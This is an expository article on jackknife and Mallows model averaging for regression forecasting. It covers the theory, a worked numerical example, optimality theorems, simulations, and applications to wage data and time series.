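# Jackknife and cross-validation model averaging for forecasting

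## Forecasting with several candidate regressions

Forecast averaging, or forecast combination, means predicting one quantity with several statistical models and taking a weighted sum of their forecasts. Forecasters use it when they have many plausible models and no good way of knowing which is best. The main technical problem is how to set the weights. Jackknife model averaging and related methods leave observations out of the estimation, predict them, and choose the weights that bring the combined predictions closest to the observed values.

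Suppose an economist wants to forecast next quarter's inflation and has a dozen possible predictors, such as past inflation, unemployment and oil prices. The candidate models are linear regressions, each with a different set of predictors. One might use only past inflation, while another uses all twelve predictors. A regression multiplies each of its predictors by a coefficient and adds the results. Least squares estimation chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors over the n past observations. Candidates are nested when each contains every predictor of the one before it, plus at least one more.

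### Bias, variance and forecast error

The usual yardstick for a forecast is its mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the expected squared gap between forecast and outcome. Write the outcome as y = μ + e, where μ is the part that the predictors could in principle explain and e is an unpredictable error with variance σ². The econometrician Bruce Hansen (2012), in *Nonparametric Sieve Regression*, splits the MSFE into three parts. If σ² is the same for every observation, a candidate m with kₘ coefficients has approximately

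MSFE(m) ≈ σ² + φₘ² + σ²kₘ/n

The first term cannot be reduced. The second is squared bias, which would remain even with unlimited data because the candidate omits predictors that matter. The third is variance, which arises because coefficients estimated from only n observations are imprecise. Each additional coefficient makes the forecast less precise.

With σ² = 1 and n = 100, each estimated coefficient adds 0.01 to the expected squared forecast error. Including a predictor that has a real effect but reduces squared bias by only 0.004 therefore makes the forecast worse. This is why a regression with all the right predictors can forecast less accurately than a smaller one that omits some of them. Gains in this field can also look tiny because σ² is usually much larger than the squared bias and estimation variance, so researchers often subtract it before they compare methods.

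### Selecting one candidate or averaging them

In model selection, the forecaster scores every candidate regression and forecasts with only the best-scoring one. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is n ln(σ̂²) + 2k, where n is the number of observations, σ̂² is the candidate's average squared residual, and k is its number of coefficients. Lower is better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with ln(n), so it penalizes each coefficient more once n reaches 8. To score a candidate by cross-validation, the forecaster drops one observation, estimates the regression on the rest, predicts the dropped observation, and repeats this for all n. The score is the average squared prediction error.

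BIC works well when one candidate model is exactly right, because the probability that it selects that model approaches one as the sample size n grows. Hansen notes that if every candidate is only an approximation, BIC tends to select models that are too small, and AIC or cross-validation is the better choice.

All three can discard a regression because of a small difference in score. In one of Hansen's examples, the candidates are splines, curves made of joined polynomial pieces, fitted to 200 simulated observations. The cross-validation scores for splines with two, three, four and five joins were 0.717, 0.722, 0.720 and 0.718. Selection keeps the two-join spline and discards the five-join spline over a difference of 0.001, which a slightly different sample could have reversed.

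An average keeps them all. Its weight vector w = (w₁, …, w_M) normally lies in the unit simplex, the set of vectors with

wₘ ≥ 0 for every m, and w₁ + … + w_M = 1

With three candidates, the simplex is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one candidate. Cui and Yang (2026) point out in *Non-nested least-squares model averaging* that the best average is never worse than the best single model, because the simplex includes its corners.

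Usually it is strictly better. Take two nested candidates, and let B be the extra squared bias of the small one and V the extra variance of the large one. The large forecast equals the small forecast plus a correction. An average with weight w on the small candidate therefore includes only a fraction 1 − w of that correction. A fraction w of the omitted effect stays missing, and a fraction 1 − w of the correction's noise comes in. Both count squared, so on top of the error that the two candidates share, the average has

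w²B + (1 − w)²V

The error is smallest when the weight on the small candidate is w = V/(B + V), the two-model formula given in *Least Squares Model Averaging* (Hansen, 2007). This weight lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever the small candidate has any extra bias. The error there is BV/(B + V), which is less than both B and V. If B and V are both 0.05, either candidate alone has an error of 0.05 and their equal-weight average has an error of 0.025. If B is 0.15 instead, the best weight on the small candidate drops to 0.25 and the error is 0.0375, still below the large candidate's 0.05.

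Xu and Zhang (2022), in *From Model Selection to Model Averaging*, proved that for nested candidates whose predictors enter in order of importance, the best average can at most halve the expected loss of the best single model in large samples. If the importance of successive predictors falls off slowly, as a power of their position in the list, averaging removes a non-negligible fraction of the loss. If it falls off exponentially, or if the forecaster includes too few candidates, averaging and selection perform equally well in large samples.

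Averaging can gain more from non-nested candidates than from nested ones, because one may forecast too high where another forecasts too low. Peng and Yang (2022) observe in *On improvability of model selection by model averaging* that when large biases cancel in this way, averaging can beat selection by an arbitrarily large margin.

Weights are conventionally restricted to the simplex, meaning that they are non-negative and sum to one, and there are decent arguments for this. Hansen and Racine (2012), in *Jackknife model averaging*, argued that for nested regressions non-negative weights are necessary for admissibility, meaning that no other estimator does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Hansen corrected this mistake in the 2012 chapter, where the necessary condition is that the running totals wₘ + … + w_M lie between 0 and 1, which is a looser requirement. Hansen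 still recommends non-negative weights. Xu and Zhang showed that for nested candidates, dropping the rule that weights sum to one brings no substantial benefit in large samples.

### Why in-sample fit fails, and two remedies

The discussion so far concerns the best possible weights, which depend on the unknown μ. Choosing weights to minimise in-sample error instead does not work, because it puts all the weight on the largest of the nested candidates, as Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023) note in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*. Any average of nested candidates is a linear combination of the largest candidate's predictors, and least squares already finds the combination with the smallest squared residuals. The largest candidate therefore gets all the weight even if its additional predictors are pure noise.

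Optimism is the amount by which in-sample accuracy overstates accuracy on new data, and it is easy to calculate for least squares. Each outcome helps determine its own fitted value, with a weight h called its leverage. An error e in the outcome moves the fitted value by h·e in the same direction, which makes the residual too small. Averaged over the sample, the squared residuals are smaller than the squared errors on new outcomes by (2/n) times the sum of σ²h. The leverages of a regression add up to its number of coefficients, k, so the difference is 2σ²k/n.

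One remedy is to add the shortfall back as a penalty. Let fₘᵢ be candidate m's fitted value for observation i. Mallows model averaging (MMA), which Hansen proposed in the 2007 paper, takes the weights in the unit simplex that minimise

C(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₘ wₘfₘᵢ)² + (2σ²/n) Σₘ wₘkₘ

The sum at the end is the weighted number of parameters. For any fixed weights, the expected value of C(w) is the expected loss of the average plus σ², which doesn't depend on the weights. The criterion is quadratic in w, so standard software minimizes it quickly. The solution often gives many of the candidates zero weight.

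MMA requires a value for σ², which in practice is estimated from the largest candidate by dividing its sum of squared residuals by n minus its number of coefficients. It also assumes equal error variances. Under heteroskedasticity, where the variance differs between observations, the true shortfall is (2/n) times the sum of σᵢ²hᵢ, which a parameter count cannot reproduce. If the noisiest observations also have the highest leverage, the penalty is too small and the large candidates get too much weight. Hansen acknowledged this limitation from the start.

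The MMA penalty is exactly right only for weights fixed in advance, but the MMA weights depend on the same data. Chen and colleagues derive the additional terms that result from this dependence. For normal errors with known σ², they prove that averaging nested regressions with a modified penalty gives strictly lower expected loss than selecting a single model by a criterion such as AIC or BIC. The result holds at any sample size, provided that successive candidates differ by at least three dimensions. It applies to a version whose weights may sum to less than one, so the forecast also shrinks towards zero.

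Plain MMA did well in Hansen's 2007 simulations, which used 50 to 1,000 observations and 11 to 30 nested candidates. In many settings its expected loss was lower than that of the best single candidate, which nobody could identify without knowing the true model. Weights based on BIC did better when the sample was small and the predictors explained little.

The other remedy is to judge the weights by held-out error. If an observation is left out of the estimation, its error term cannot pull the forecast towards it. This approach therefore requires no correction for optimism, no estimate of σ², and no assumption of equal variances. The expected cross-validation score of a regression is exactly its MSFE with n − 1 observations. Jackknife model averaging (JMA), the method of Hansen and Racine, applies the same score to a weight vector instead of a single candidate.

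*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) reports that weights from cross-validation can perform poorly on small data sets, even with regularisation, which penalises erratic weights. On real data, though, averaging with held-out weights has compared well with selecting a single model. Cui and Yang estimate regressions on one part of the sample and use squared error on the other part both to set the weights and to look for better candidates. Their procedure had lower average test error than all six selection methods they tried on 26 of 32 data sets. Some of the improvement presumably comes from the search for candidates.

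### Asymptotic optimality

Most theorems about these methods have the same form. Define the loss of a weight vector as the average squared distance between the combined fit and μ:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (μᵢ − Σₘ wₘfₘᵢ)²

Weights ŵ chosen from the data are asymptotically optimal if

L(ŵ) / min L(w) → 1 in probability as n grows

where the minimum runs over all permitted weight vectors. The denominator is the loss of the best weights, which only someone who knew μ could compute. Some theorems use expected loss, or risk, instead.

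The guarantee is only relative to the best average of the candidates on the list, so if all of them omit an important predictor, optimal weights can still give a poor forecast. Hansen's 2007 proof covered only nested candidates and weights on a grid such as 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, but later work removed both restrictions. The theorems also typically assume that no candidate is exactly right. For example, Peng (2025), in *Mallows-type model averaging*, cites a condition due to Xinyu Zhang that M²/(nR) must go to zero, where M is the number of candidates, n is the sample size, and R is the expected loss of the best average. When some candidate with k coefficients is exactly right, nR cannot exceed σ²k, where σ² is the error variance, so the condition fails.

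Asymptotic results also guarantee nothing for a sample of 80 observations, but Peng supplies bounds for finite samples. If μ is bounded on average and the estimate of σ² is accurate enough, the expected loss of MMA exceeds that of the best average by at most a constant times √(M/n). Peng does not give the constant, but the bound does not improve with more data if the number of candidates M grows as fast as the number of observations n.

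### The history before 2012

Bates and Granger introduced forecast combination in 1969. *Least-squares forecast averaging* (Hansen, 2008) describes the classic version of their method, which weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its past error variance. This rule ignores overlap between forecasts, so it does not reduce the weights of two that are nearly identical. In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan proposed regressing the outcomes on the past forecasts and using the coefficients as weights, which does take the overlap into account.

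Stone and other statisticians introduced cross-validation in 1974 as a way of choosing a regression. In *Stacked Generalization*, Wolpert (1992) trained several models on part of the data, used them to predict the rest, and trained a second-level model on those predictions. In 1996 Breiman made this practical with "stacking", a linear combination of the models whose non-negative weights minimise cross-validated squared error. Chen and colleagues report that in Breiman's experiments the stack had lower error than the single model with the best cross-validation score, and the weights summed to about one although they were not constrained to.

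Mallows published his criterion for selecting a regression in 1973. Blaker used it in 1999 to average two nested regressions, in a paper that Peng calls early but not very well known, and Hansen's 2007 paper extended the idea to any number of nested candidates. Hansen's 2008 paper applied it to forecasting and compared it with other methods, including equal weights, a simple average that has done surprisingly well in practice. The paper showed that the Mallows criterion is an approximately unbiased estimate of the one-step-ahead MSFE, up to a constant, for stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Hansen conjectured, but did not prove, that the MMA weights are asymptotically optimal for such series.

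Econometricians and the stacking researchers had little contact in these years. Hansen and Racine write that they discovered Wolpert's and Breiman's papers only after first submitting their own. They also write that those papers gave simulation evidence for choosing weights by cross-validation but no theory.

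## Independent observations: Hansen and Racine's jackknife model averaging

Hansen and Racine developed JMA for n independent observations whose error variances may differ in an unknown way, within bounds. The method starts from the jackknife residual ẽₘᵢ, which is candidate m's error in predicting yᵢ from the other n − 1 observations.

### From residuals to weights

Computed literally, these residuals take n regressions per candidate, or 15,780 regressions for 30 candidates and 526 observations. Least squares allows a shortcut. If êₘᵢ is the ordinary residual from the regression on all n observations, and hₘᵢ is the leverage of observation i, then

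ẽₘᵢ = êₘᵢ / (1 − hₘᵢ)

To see why, suppose we replace yᵢ with the value that the other observations predict for it. The new point lies exactly on the line fitted to the others, so including it doesn't change the line, and the fitted value at i equals the held-out prediction. Restoring the real yᵢ changes the outcome by ẽₘᵢ and, by the definition of leverage, changes the fitted value by hₘᵢẽₘᵢ. The ordinary residual is the difference between these changes, so êₘᵢ = (1 − hₘᵢ)ẽₘᵢ. We can therefore compute all of a candidate model's held-out residuals from one regression, as êₘᵢ/(1 − hₘᵢ).

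The adjustment is small for ordinary observations and large for influential ones. A leverage of 0.05 raises the squared residual by 11%, a leverage of 0.6 multiplies it by 6.25, and a leverage of 0.9 multiplies it by 100.

Because the weights sum to one, the held-out error of the combined forecast is the weighted average of the candidates' jackknife residuals. Its mean square is the cross-validation criterion:

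CV(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (Σₘ wₘẽₘᵢ)² = w′Sw, where Sₘₗ = (1/n) Σᵢ ẽₘᵢẽₗᵢ

S is a matrix with one row and one column per candidate. Its diagonal holds each candidate's cross-validation score. An off-diagonal entry is large when two candidates tend to miss the same observations in the same direction. The JMA weights are the vector w in the unit simplex that minimises w′Sw.

The constraints rule out a formula for the solution, but R and MATLAB have routines for quadratic programming, the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints. For software without such a routine, Hansen offers a method that uses only least squares. It regresses the outcomes on the M held-out predictions, with the coefficients forced to sum to one, then drops the candidate with the most negative coefficient and repeats until none is negative. This takes at most M rounds. Because the method never readmits a dropped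 candidate, the result is close to the minimum but not always exact.

### Five observations worked by hand

Take x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and y = −3, 1, 0, −1, 3. Candidate 1 has only an intercept, and candidate 2 adds x. On the full sample, candidate 1 gives the flat line y = 0 and candidate 2 gives y = x. Every observation has leverage 1/5 in candidate 1. In candidate 2 the leverage is 1/5 + x²/10, so the end points have the most influence.

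| x | y | Candidate 1: residual | leverage | jackknife residual | Candidate 2: residual | leverage | jackknife residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | −3 | 0.2 | −3.75 | −1 | 0.6 | −2.50 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.25 | −2 | 0.3 | −2.86 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 3.75 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.50 |

We can check the top row without the shortcut by dropping the observation at x = −2 and refitting. The other four outcomes average 0.75, so candidate 1's error is −3 − 0.75 = −3.75. The least squares line through the other four points is 0.5 + 0.5x, which predicts −0.5 at x = −2, so its error is −2.5.

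Averaging the squares and cross-products of the jackknife residuals gives

S₁₁ = 6.25, S₂₂ = 5.765, S₁₂ = 5.179

With weight w on candidate 2, the criterion is 6.25(1 − w)² + 2(5.179)w(1 − w) + 5.765w². It is smallest at

w = (S₁₁ − S₁₂) / (S₁₁ + S₂₂ − 2S₁₂) = 1.071 / 1.658 = 0.646

where it equals 5.558, lower than either candidate's own score. At x = 3 candidate 1 forecasts 0 and candidate 2 forecasts 3, so the JMA forecast is 0.646 × 3 = 1.94.

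Choosing weights by in-sample fit puts a weight of 1 on candidate 2 and forecasts 3, because adding x halves the average squared residual within the sample, from 4 to 2. Selection by cross-validation also takes candidate 2 and forecasts 3, even though the held-out error falls only from 6.25 to 5.765, about 8%. MMA puts 0.667 on candidate 2 and forecasts 2.00, close to JMA. Unlike JMA, MMA uses an estimate of the error variance, which here comes from the larger candidate and is its sum of squared residuals, 10, divided by 5 − 2, or 3.33. In this example the MMA weight is 1 − σ̂²/10, so a variance estimate of 2 would have given 0.8 and an estimate of 6 would have given 0.4.

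The JMA weight is also imprecise. Moving w away from 0.646 raises the criterion by only 1.658 times the squared distance, so equal weights give 5.593, compared with the minimum of 5.558. With five observations, we can hardly distinguish the two.

With two candidates, both get a positive weight exactly when S₁₂ is smaller than both S₁₁ and S₂₂. With more candidates, each weight depends on the whole matrix, and a candidate with a good individual score can get zero weight. In Hansen's spline example, JMA gives the splines with zero to five joins weights of 0.02, 0.17, 0.35, 0, 0 and 0.46. The splines with three and four joins get zero weight even though they scored almost as well as those with two and five. The one-join spline scored clearly worse (0.735 against 0.717 for the best), but presumably gets a positive weight because its errors are less like those of the five-join spline.

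### Why the criterion needs no penalty

Like a fitted value, a held-out prediction is a weighted sum of outcomes, but it puts zero weight on the outcome it predicts. For the observation at x = −2, candidate 2's fitted value puts weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2 on the five outcomes, while its held-out prediction puts 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on them. Candidate 1's held-out prediction puts 0 on the first outcome and 0.25 on each of the other four. Any average of the two held-out predictions therefore also puts zero weight on the first outcome.

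Collect these weights for all observations in a matrix P̃(w), whose row i shows how the outcomes combine to predict yᵢ. Its diagonal is zero. Write yᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ, and let μ̃ᵢ(w) be the combined held-out prediction. The criterion then has three parts:

CV(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ² + (1/n) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̃ᵢ(w))² + (2/n) Σᵢ eᵢ(μᵢ − μ̃ᵢ(w))

The first term does not depend on the weights. The second is the loss of the held-out predictions, which is the quantity to minimise. The cross term at the end could spoil the comparison. For fixed weights its expected value is

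−(2/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ P̃ᵢⱼ(w) E(eᵢeⱼ)

The terms with i = j are zero because P̃ᵢᵢ is zero, and those with i ≠ j have expectation zero because the observations are independent. The expected sum is therefore zero, even if the variances are unequal. For this reason, Hansen and Racine describe CV(w) as a Mallows criterion whose penalty is zero.

Independence, on the other hand, is essential. If neighbouring errors are correlated, the products with i ≠ j no longer vanish, and the criterion favours candidates that exploit the correlation. (Zhang and colleagues extended the optimality result in 2013 to some time-series models, according to *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025).)

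Jackknife and Mallows model averaging are close when leverage is low. For small h, 1/(1 − h)² is about 1 + 2h, so a candidate's cross-validation score is about its in-sample error plus (2/n) Σᵢ êᵢ²hᵢ. The added term estimates the optimism of in-sample fit, using each observation's squared residual in place of its unknown variance. When the variances are equal, the sum is roughly σ²k, and the added term is roughly the Mallows penalty. The approximation is useless at a leverage of 0.6, where it gives 2.2 instead of the true factor of 6.25.

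Like the Mallows penalty, the zero-diagonal argument is exact only for weights fixed in advance. The minimum of the criterion, 5.558 in the example, therefore understates the final forecast's expected error. Estimating that error without this bias requires additional observations that were not used to choose the weights.

### Why the weights are non-negative and sum to one

The example also shows that unrestricted weights can produce a bad forecast. The five outcomes sum to zero, so the mean of any four of them is −1/4 times the fifth. A combination with a weight of −4 on candidate 1 and 0 on candidate 2 therefore predicts all five held-out outcomes perfectly. But its forecast is zero for every x, because candidate 1's full-sample fit is zero. Requiring the weights to sum to one is enough to exclude this solution.

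The original argument for also requiring non-negative weights comes from decision theory. An averaged regression rescales separate parts of the data, and it can be admissible only if every scaling factor lies between 0 and 1. A factor above 1 exaggerates an estimated effect, and a negative factor reverses it. Non-negative weights that sum to 1 always satisfy this condition, whether or not the candidates are nested. For nested candidates, the scaling factors are the running totals wₘ + … + w_M, because the predictors that enter with candidate m appear in it and in every larger one. Hansen's corrected condition therefore restricts these totals rather than the individual weights. For example, it allows the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, because their running totals are 1, 0.5 and 0.8.

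Such weights can even be the best ones. Guangyuan Cui and Yuhong Yang worked out the ideal running totals for nested regressions with equal error variances, in a different paper from the one on non-nested averaging, which Yang wrote with Bosen Cui. Let θⱼ² be the additional signal that predictor j explains when it enters. According to Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, the ideal total for predictor j is

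θⱼ² / (θⱼ² + σ²/n)

This always lies between 0 and 1. If the predictors enter in order of importance, the totals decline along the list, so the weights are non-negative. For example, if σ²/n = 0.01 and the two predictors after the intercept have θ² = 0.04 and 0.01, the ideal totals are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the two predictors enter in the opposite order, the ideal weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8.

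If the forecaster requires non-negative weights in the second case, the best choice gives both predictors the same total weight, 0.714. The expected loss from the two predictors is then 0.0143 instead of 0.0130, an increase of 10%. The best single candidate, which includes both, has an expected loss of 0.02, so selecting one model raises the loss much more than requiring non-negative weights does.

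There is also a practical reason for the restriction. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, point out that unrestricted weights are likely to include negative ones when the candidate forecasts are highly correlated. In a simple case with unbiased forecasts, imposing the simplex has the same effect as shrinking the estimated variances and covariances of the forecasts before choosing the weights. Restricted weights cannot fit the training data better than unrestricted ones, and they may add bias. The restriction still seems sensible for JMA, because candidate regressions that share most of their predictors produce highly correlated forecasts.

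### The optimality theorem

Hansen and Racine proved that the JMA weights are asymptotically optimal among the weights on a grid with steps of 1/N, like the one in Hansen's 2007 proof. Let ξ be n times the expected loss of the best weight vector. The theorem for linear regressions assumes that

- the observations are a random sample, the error variances stay above some positive number, and the errors have bounded moments up to order 4(N + 1);
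- the largest leverage in any candidate goes to zero as n grows;
- ξ goes to infinity;
- the largest number of candidates with the same number of coefficients grows more slowly than ξ^(1/N).

The result holds for both loss and expected loss.

The proof has two main steps. The first shows that the chosen weights do as well as possible for the held-out predictions, which come from regressions on n − 1 observations. This follows from results that Li proved in 1987 and Andrews extended to unequal variances in 1991, which apply because the criterion is a Mallows criterion without a penalty. The second step extends the result to the forecaster's regressions, which use all n observations. Because leverage vanishes, the two sets of regressions are equally accurate in the limit, uniformly over all the weights on the grid.

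**Leverage.** The average leverage in a regression is k/n, so the condition requires even the largest candidate model to have a negligible number of coefficients relative to the sample size. It also excludes a predictor that is non-zero for only one observation. That observation has a leverage of 1 and a residual of zero, so the formula for its jackknife residual divides zero by zero. Hansen and Racine call the condition reasonable, which it is with a few predictors and thousands of observations. It is far from satisfied in small samples when the candidates have many coefficients, as in the five-observation example, where the end points have leverages of 0.6.

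The 2012 theorem is also about accuracy at the predictor values already in the sample, but a forecaster usually faces new ones. In the later chapter, Hansen extended the result to new values for polynomial and spline regressions, provided the number of coefficients grows no faster than n^(1/4) for polynomials and n^(1/3) for splines.

The theorem restricts the weights to a grid because its proof sums a quantity over all permitted weight vectors, and there must be countably many of them. Hansen and Racine call the grid an artifact of the proof and, in practice, minimise the cross-validation criterion over the whole simplex, so the theorem does not strictly cover the estimator they recommend.

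A finer grid also requires the errors to have higher bounded moments. Steps of 0.1 require bounded moments up to order 44, which normal errors have. Errors from a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom have moments only below order 10, so the theorem applies only with N = 1. The weights can then be only 0 or 1, so the method selects a single model instead of averaging.

The best average on the grid is also not always close to the best average overall. Peng, Li and Yang (2023), in *On optimality of Mallows model averaging*, studied nested candidates with equal error variances. If the importance of successive predictors declines like a power of their position, the smallest expected loss on any fixed grid stays above that on the full simplex by a constant factor between 1 and 2, however large the sample. This result concerns the smallest achievable loss, not how the weights are chosen, so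 it applies to JMA's grid as much as to MMA's. If importance declines exponentially, restricting the weights to a grid makes no difference in the limit. When the decline is slow and there are enough candidates, the best average on a grid is still substantially better than the best single candidate.

An older proof of MMA's optimality allows the whole simplex but limits the list of candidates. Peng and colleagues showed that, with predictors in order of importance, this limit excludes the best single candidate. If θⱼ = 1/j, the average's loss then shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/3), whereas selection from the full list would achieve n^(−1/2). They proved that MMA with nested candidates is optimal on the full simplex without this limit, provided the predictors' importance does not decline too fast. Their proof assumes errors with equal variances, the case where JMA has the least advantage.

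**Non-nested candidates.** Nested candidates satisfy the last condition automatically, since each has a different number of coefficients. Non-nested lists can easily violate it, since ten predictors yield 252 regressions with five predictors each, and twenty yield 184,756 with ten each. If ξ grows like √n and N is 10, the number of equally large candidates must grow more slowly than n^(1/20), which is about 2 when n is a million. In effect, the theorem requires that number to be bounded.

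This is partly a weakness of the proof, but a better proof could not remove every limit. Peng and colleagues showed that if the forecaster knows nothing about which predictors matter more, no procedure can in general match the best average over all subsets. Cui and Yang, in the paper on non-nested averaging, proved that their search for candidates does match it in one special setting, with uncorrelated predictors, normal errors and a positive fraction of effects close to the noise level. Their benchmark is the best average that could be estimated on the part of the sample used for fitting. In their simulations the search also predicted better than JMA and MMA applied to nested candidates, so a forecaster who runs JMA on a single nested list may lose accuracy.

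The theorem does not cover the case where a candidate model of fixed size is correct, because ξ then stays bounded. *On Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging* (2024) still listed JMA's behaviour in this case, under unequal variances, as a question for future work.

Hansen and Racine regretted the restriction to random samples, because choosing the number of lags in a time-series regression is a natural use for averaging. They expected JMA to work when the errors cannot be predicted from the past, but called the extension technically challenging.

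Hansen's chapter tested JMA in finite samples by simulating a sine curve with unequal error variances, estimated by quadratic splines on 50 to 1,000 observations. JMA had lower error than selection by cross-validation, AIC or a small-sample version of AIC in every setting. But Hansen reports that the ratio of its error to that of the best possible average approached one "extremely slowly". Asymptotic optimality seems a poor guide to how close JMA is to the best average at n = 1,000, though the ranking of the methods was clear in much smaller samples.

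### Simulations with equal and unequal variances

The simulation in Hansen and Racine's paper compares JMA with MMA and with selection by AIC, BIC and cross-validation. The outcome depends on an intercept and a long list of independent standard normal predictors, with the j-th coefficient proportional to j^(−α−1/2). The candidate models are nested, and there are 9, 11, 13 and 14 of them at n = 25, 50, 75 and 100. Together the predictors explain between about 10% and 80% of the variance of the outcome. For each setting, Hansen and Racine average the squared error over 10,000 simulated samples and divide by the error of the best single candidate, which a forecaster would not know.

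With equal variances, JMA had the lowest error at every sample size and signal strength. Its lead over MMA was small, and the two became indistinguishable as n grew, which is consistent with the expansion above.

With unequal variances, JMA again performed best throughout, and its lead over MMA was much larger, especially when the predictors explained little. In this design the standard deviation of the error is the square of x₂, the first predictor after the intercept. Observations with extreme values of x₂ are therefore both the noisiest and the most influential on its coefficient.

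In large samples, the MMA penalty for each coefficient is about 2 × 3/n, because the average error variance is the fourth moment of a standard normal variable, which is 3. This penalty is correct for every predictor except x₂. The optimism from estimating the coefficient of x₂ is 2/n times the sixth moment, which is 15, so MMA underpenalises this coefficient by a factor of five. Every candidate except the intercept-only model contains x₂, so MMA gives the intercept-only model too little weight. This mistake matters most when the signal is weak, which fits the pattern in the results.

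The design is unfavourable to MMA, so the simulation shows what JMA can gain in such a case, not what it gains on typical data. The two designs differ in the amount of noise as well as its distribution, because the average variance is 3 here and 1 in the design with equal variances. Hansen and Racine report qualitatively similar results for other forms of unequal variance. They show figures only for α = 1/2, the slowest decline of the three they simulated, and averaging has the most to gain over selection when the decline is slow.

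### Predicting wages

Hansen and Racine ran a test on real data, using a textbook sample of 526 workers from the 1976 US Current Population Survey to predict the logarithm of average hourly earnings. They drew a training set at random, used it to choose weights or a single candidate model, and measured the squared prediction error for the remaining workers. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits at each training size and took the median error.

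The first list of candidates has thirty regressions on variables such as education, experience, sex, region and occupation, ranging from an intercept alone to a model with 30 coefficients. The second has eleven regressions built from only five variables. The smallest has one predictor, and the largest has 64 coefficients, with cubic terms and interactions among all the variables. The table gives each method's median error divided by JMA's, so a number above 1 means the method forecast worse than JMA.

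| Candidates | Training size | AIC | BIC | Cross-validated selection | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty, up to 30 coefficients | 100 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| | 200 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| | 500 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Eleven, up to 64 coefficients | 100 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4.46 |
| | 200 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| | 300 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| | 500 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

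On the first list, averaging clearly helps with 100 workers, and the kind of averaging hardly matters. With 500 workers, the methods are nearly tied. Two kernel regressions, which estimate the wage curve without a fixed formula, had 1.8 to 4.1 times JMA's error on this list.

On the second list, JMA has no advantage over cross-validated selection. With 100 workers, selection is 2% better than JMA, and BIC does as well as JMA. Hansen and Racine conclude that JMA's performance is "not worse" than the alternatives, which is nearly but not exactly right.

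MMA's 4.46 stands out. Hansen and Racine suggest that MMA is sensitive to its estimate of σ², which comes from the largest candidate. With 64 coefficients and 100 workers, that estimate has only 36 degrees of freedom. Even if the errors were normal with equal variances, its standard error would be about 24% of the true value. The MMA penalty is proportional to the estimate, so when the estimate is too low, the largest candidates get too much weight. The risk bound in Peng and colleagues is consistent with this, since it includes a term for the error in σ̂² that grows with the ratio of the largest candidate's coefficients to n. Here the ratio is 0.64, so a poor variance estimate hurts MMA considerably. For the first list the ratio is 0.30 at the same training size, and MMA did fine.

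The variance estimate is probably only part of the explanation. The 4.46 is a ratio of medians, so MMA did badly in a typical split, not only in those where σ̂² came out low. The Mallows penalty also measures accuracy for new outcomes at the predictor values in the sample, where a regression with 64 coefficients adds 0.64σ² to the squared forecast error. For new workers, with new predictor values, it adds about 1.83σ² if the predictors are normally distributed, and cubic terms are likely to do worse. MMA would therefore give the largest candidate too much weight even if it used the true σ².

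JMA avoids both problems. It predicts each worker's wage from a regression that leaves that worker out. The average leverage in the largest candidate model is 0.64, so many of its jackknife residuals are several times its ordinary ones. The model's diagonal entry in S is therefore large, and the quadratic program gives it little or no weight. MMA's disadvantage shrinks as the training sample grows. Its error is 1.11 times JMA's with 200 workers and 1.04 times with 300. With 500, MMA is 1% ahead, but only 26 workers remain in each split to test the forecasts on.

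## Time series and multi-step forecasts

JMA needs no penalty because it predicts yᵢ from observations whose errors are unrelated to eᵢ. In a time series, neighbouring observations are usually related. The effect on JMA depends on whether the errors are correlated over time or only the predictors are.

### One-step forecasts

Predictors that are correlated over time do little harm. Suppose we regress quarterly inflation on its own past values, and the regression captures everything about the next quarter that is predictable from the past. Each error is then uncorrelated with earlier ones, so the products eᵢeⱼ still average to zero. The zero-diagonal argument becomes approximate, however, because leaving out one quarter's row doesn't remove that quarter's inflation from the sample. It is still a predictor in the next row, so the held-out regression depends slightly on the error we wanted to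 exclude.

Correlated errors are more harmful. Suppose the correlation between consecutive quarters is 0.9 for a predictor and 0.5 for the error, both correlations decay geometrically with the lag, and the two series are independent of each other. Estimating that predictor's coefficient then makes the in-sample fit too optimistic by (1 + 0.45)/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 2.6 times the usual 2σ²/n. Leave-one-out cross-validation corrects for only the usual amount, so large candidate models look better than they are.

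*Model averaging by jackknife criterion in models with dependent data* (Zhang, Wan and Zou, 2013) proves that JMA is asymptotically optimal in two settings with dependent data. In the first, the errors are correlated over time but the predictors are strictly exogenous, meaning unrelated to the errors in any period. In the second, the outcome follows an infinite-order autoregression, so it depends on all its own past values, while each candidate model includes only a finite number of them. The theorem allows any weights in the unit simplex, whereas Hansen and Racine's proof restricts them to a grid.

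*Optimal Multistep VAR Forecast Averaging* (Liao and Tsay, 2020) requires the longest candidate autoregression to have slightly fewer than T^(1/6) lags, up to a constant, where T is the number of periods. If all moments of the shocks are bounded, the limit rises to nearly T^(1/2). With 1,000 periods and a constant of one, these limits are about 3 and 32 lags, respectively. The distribution of the shocks must also be smooth enough that no short interval contains much probability. This makes samples with nearly collinear lags, where least squares estimates become extremely large, sufficiently rare.

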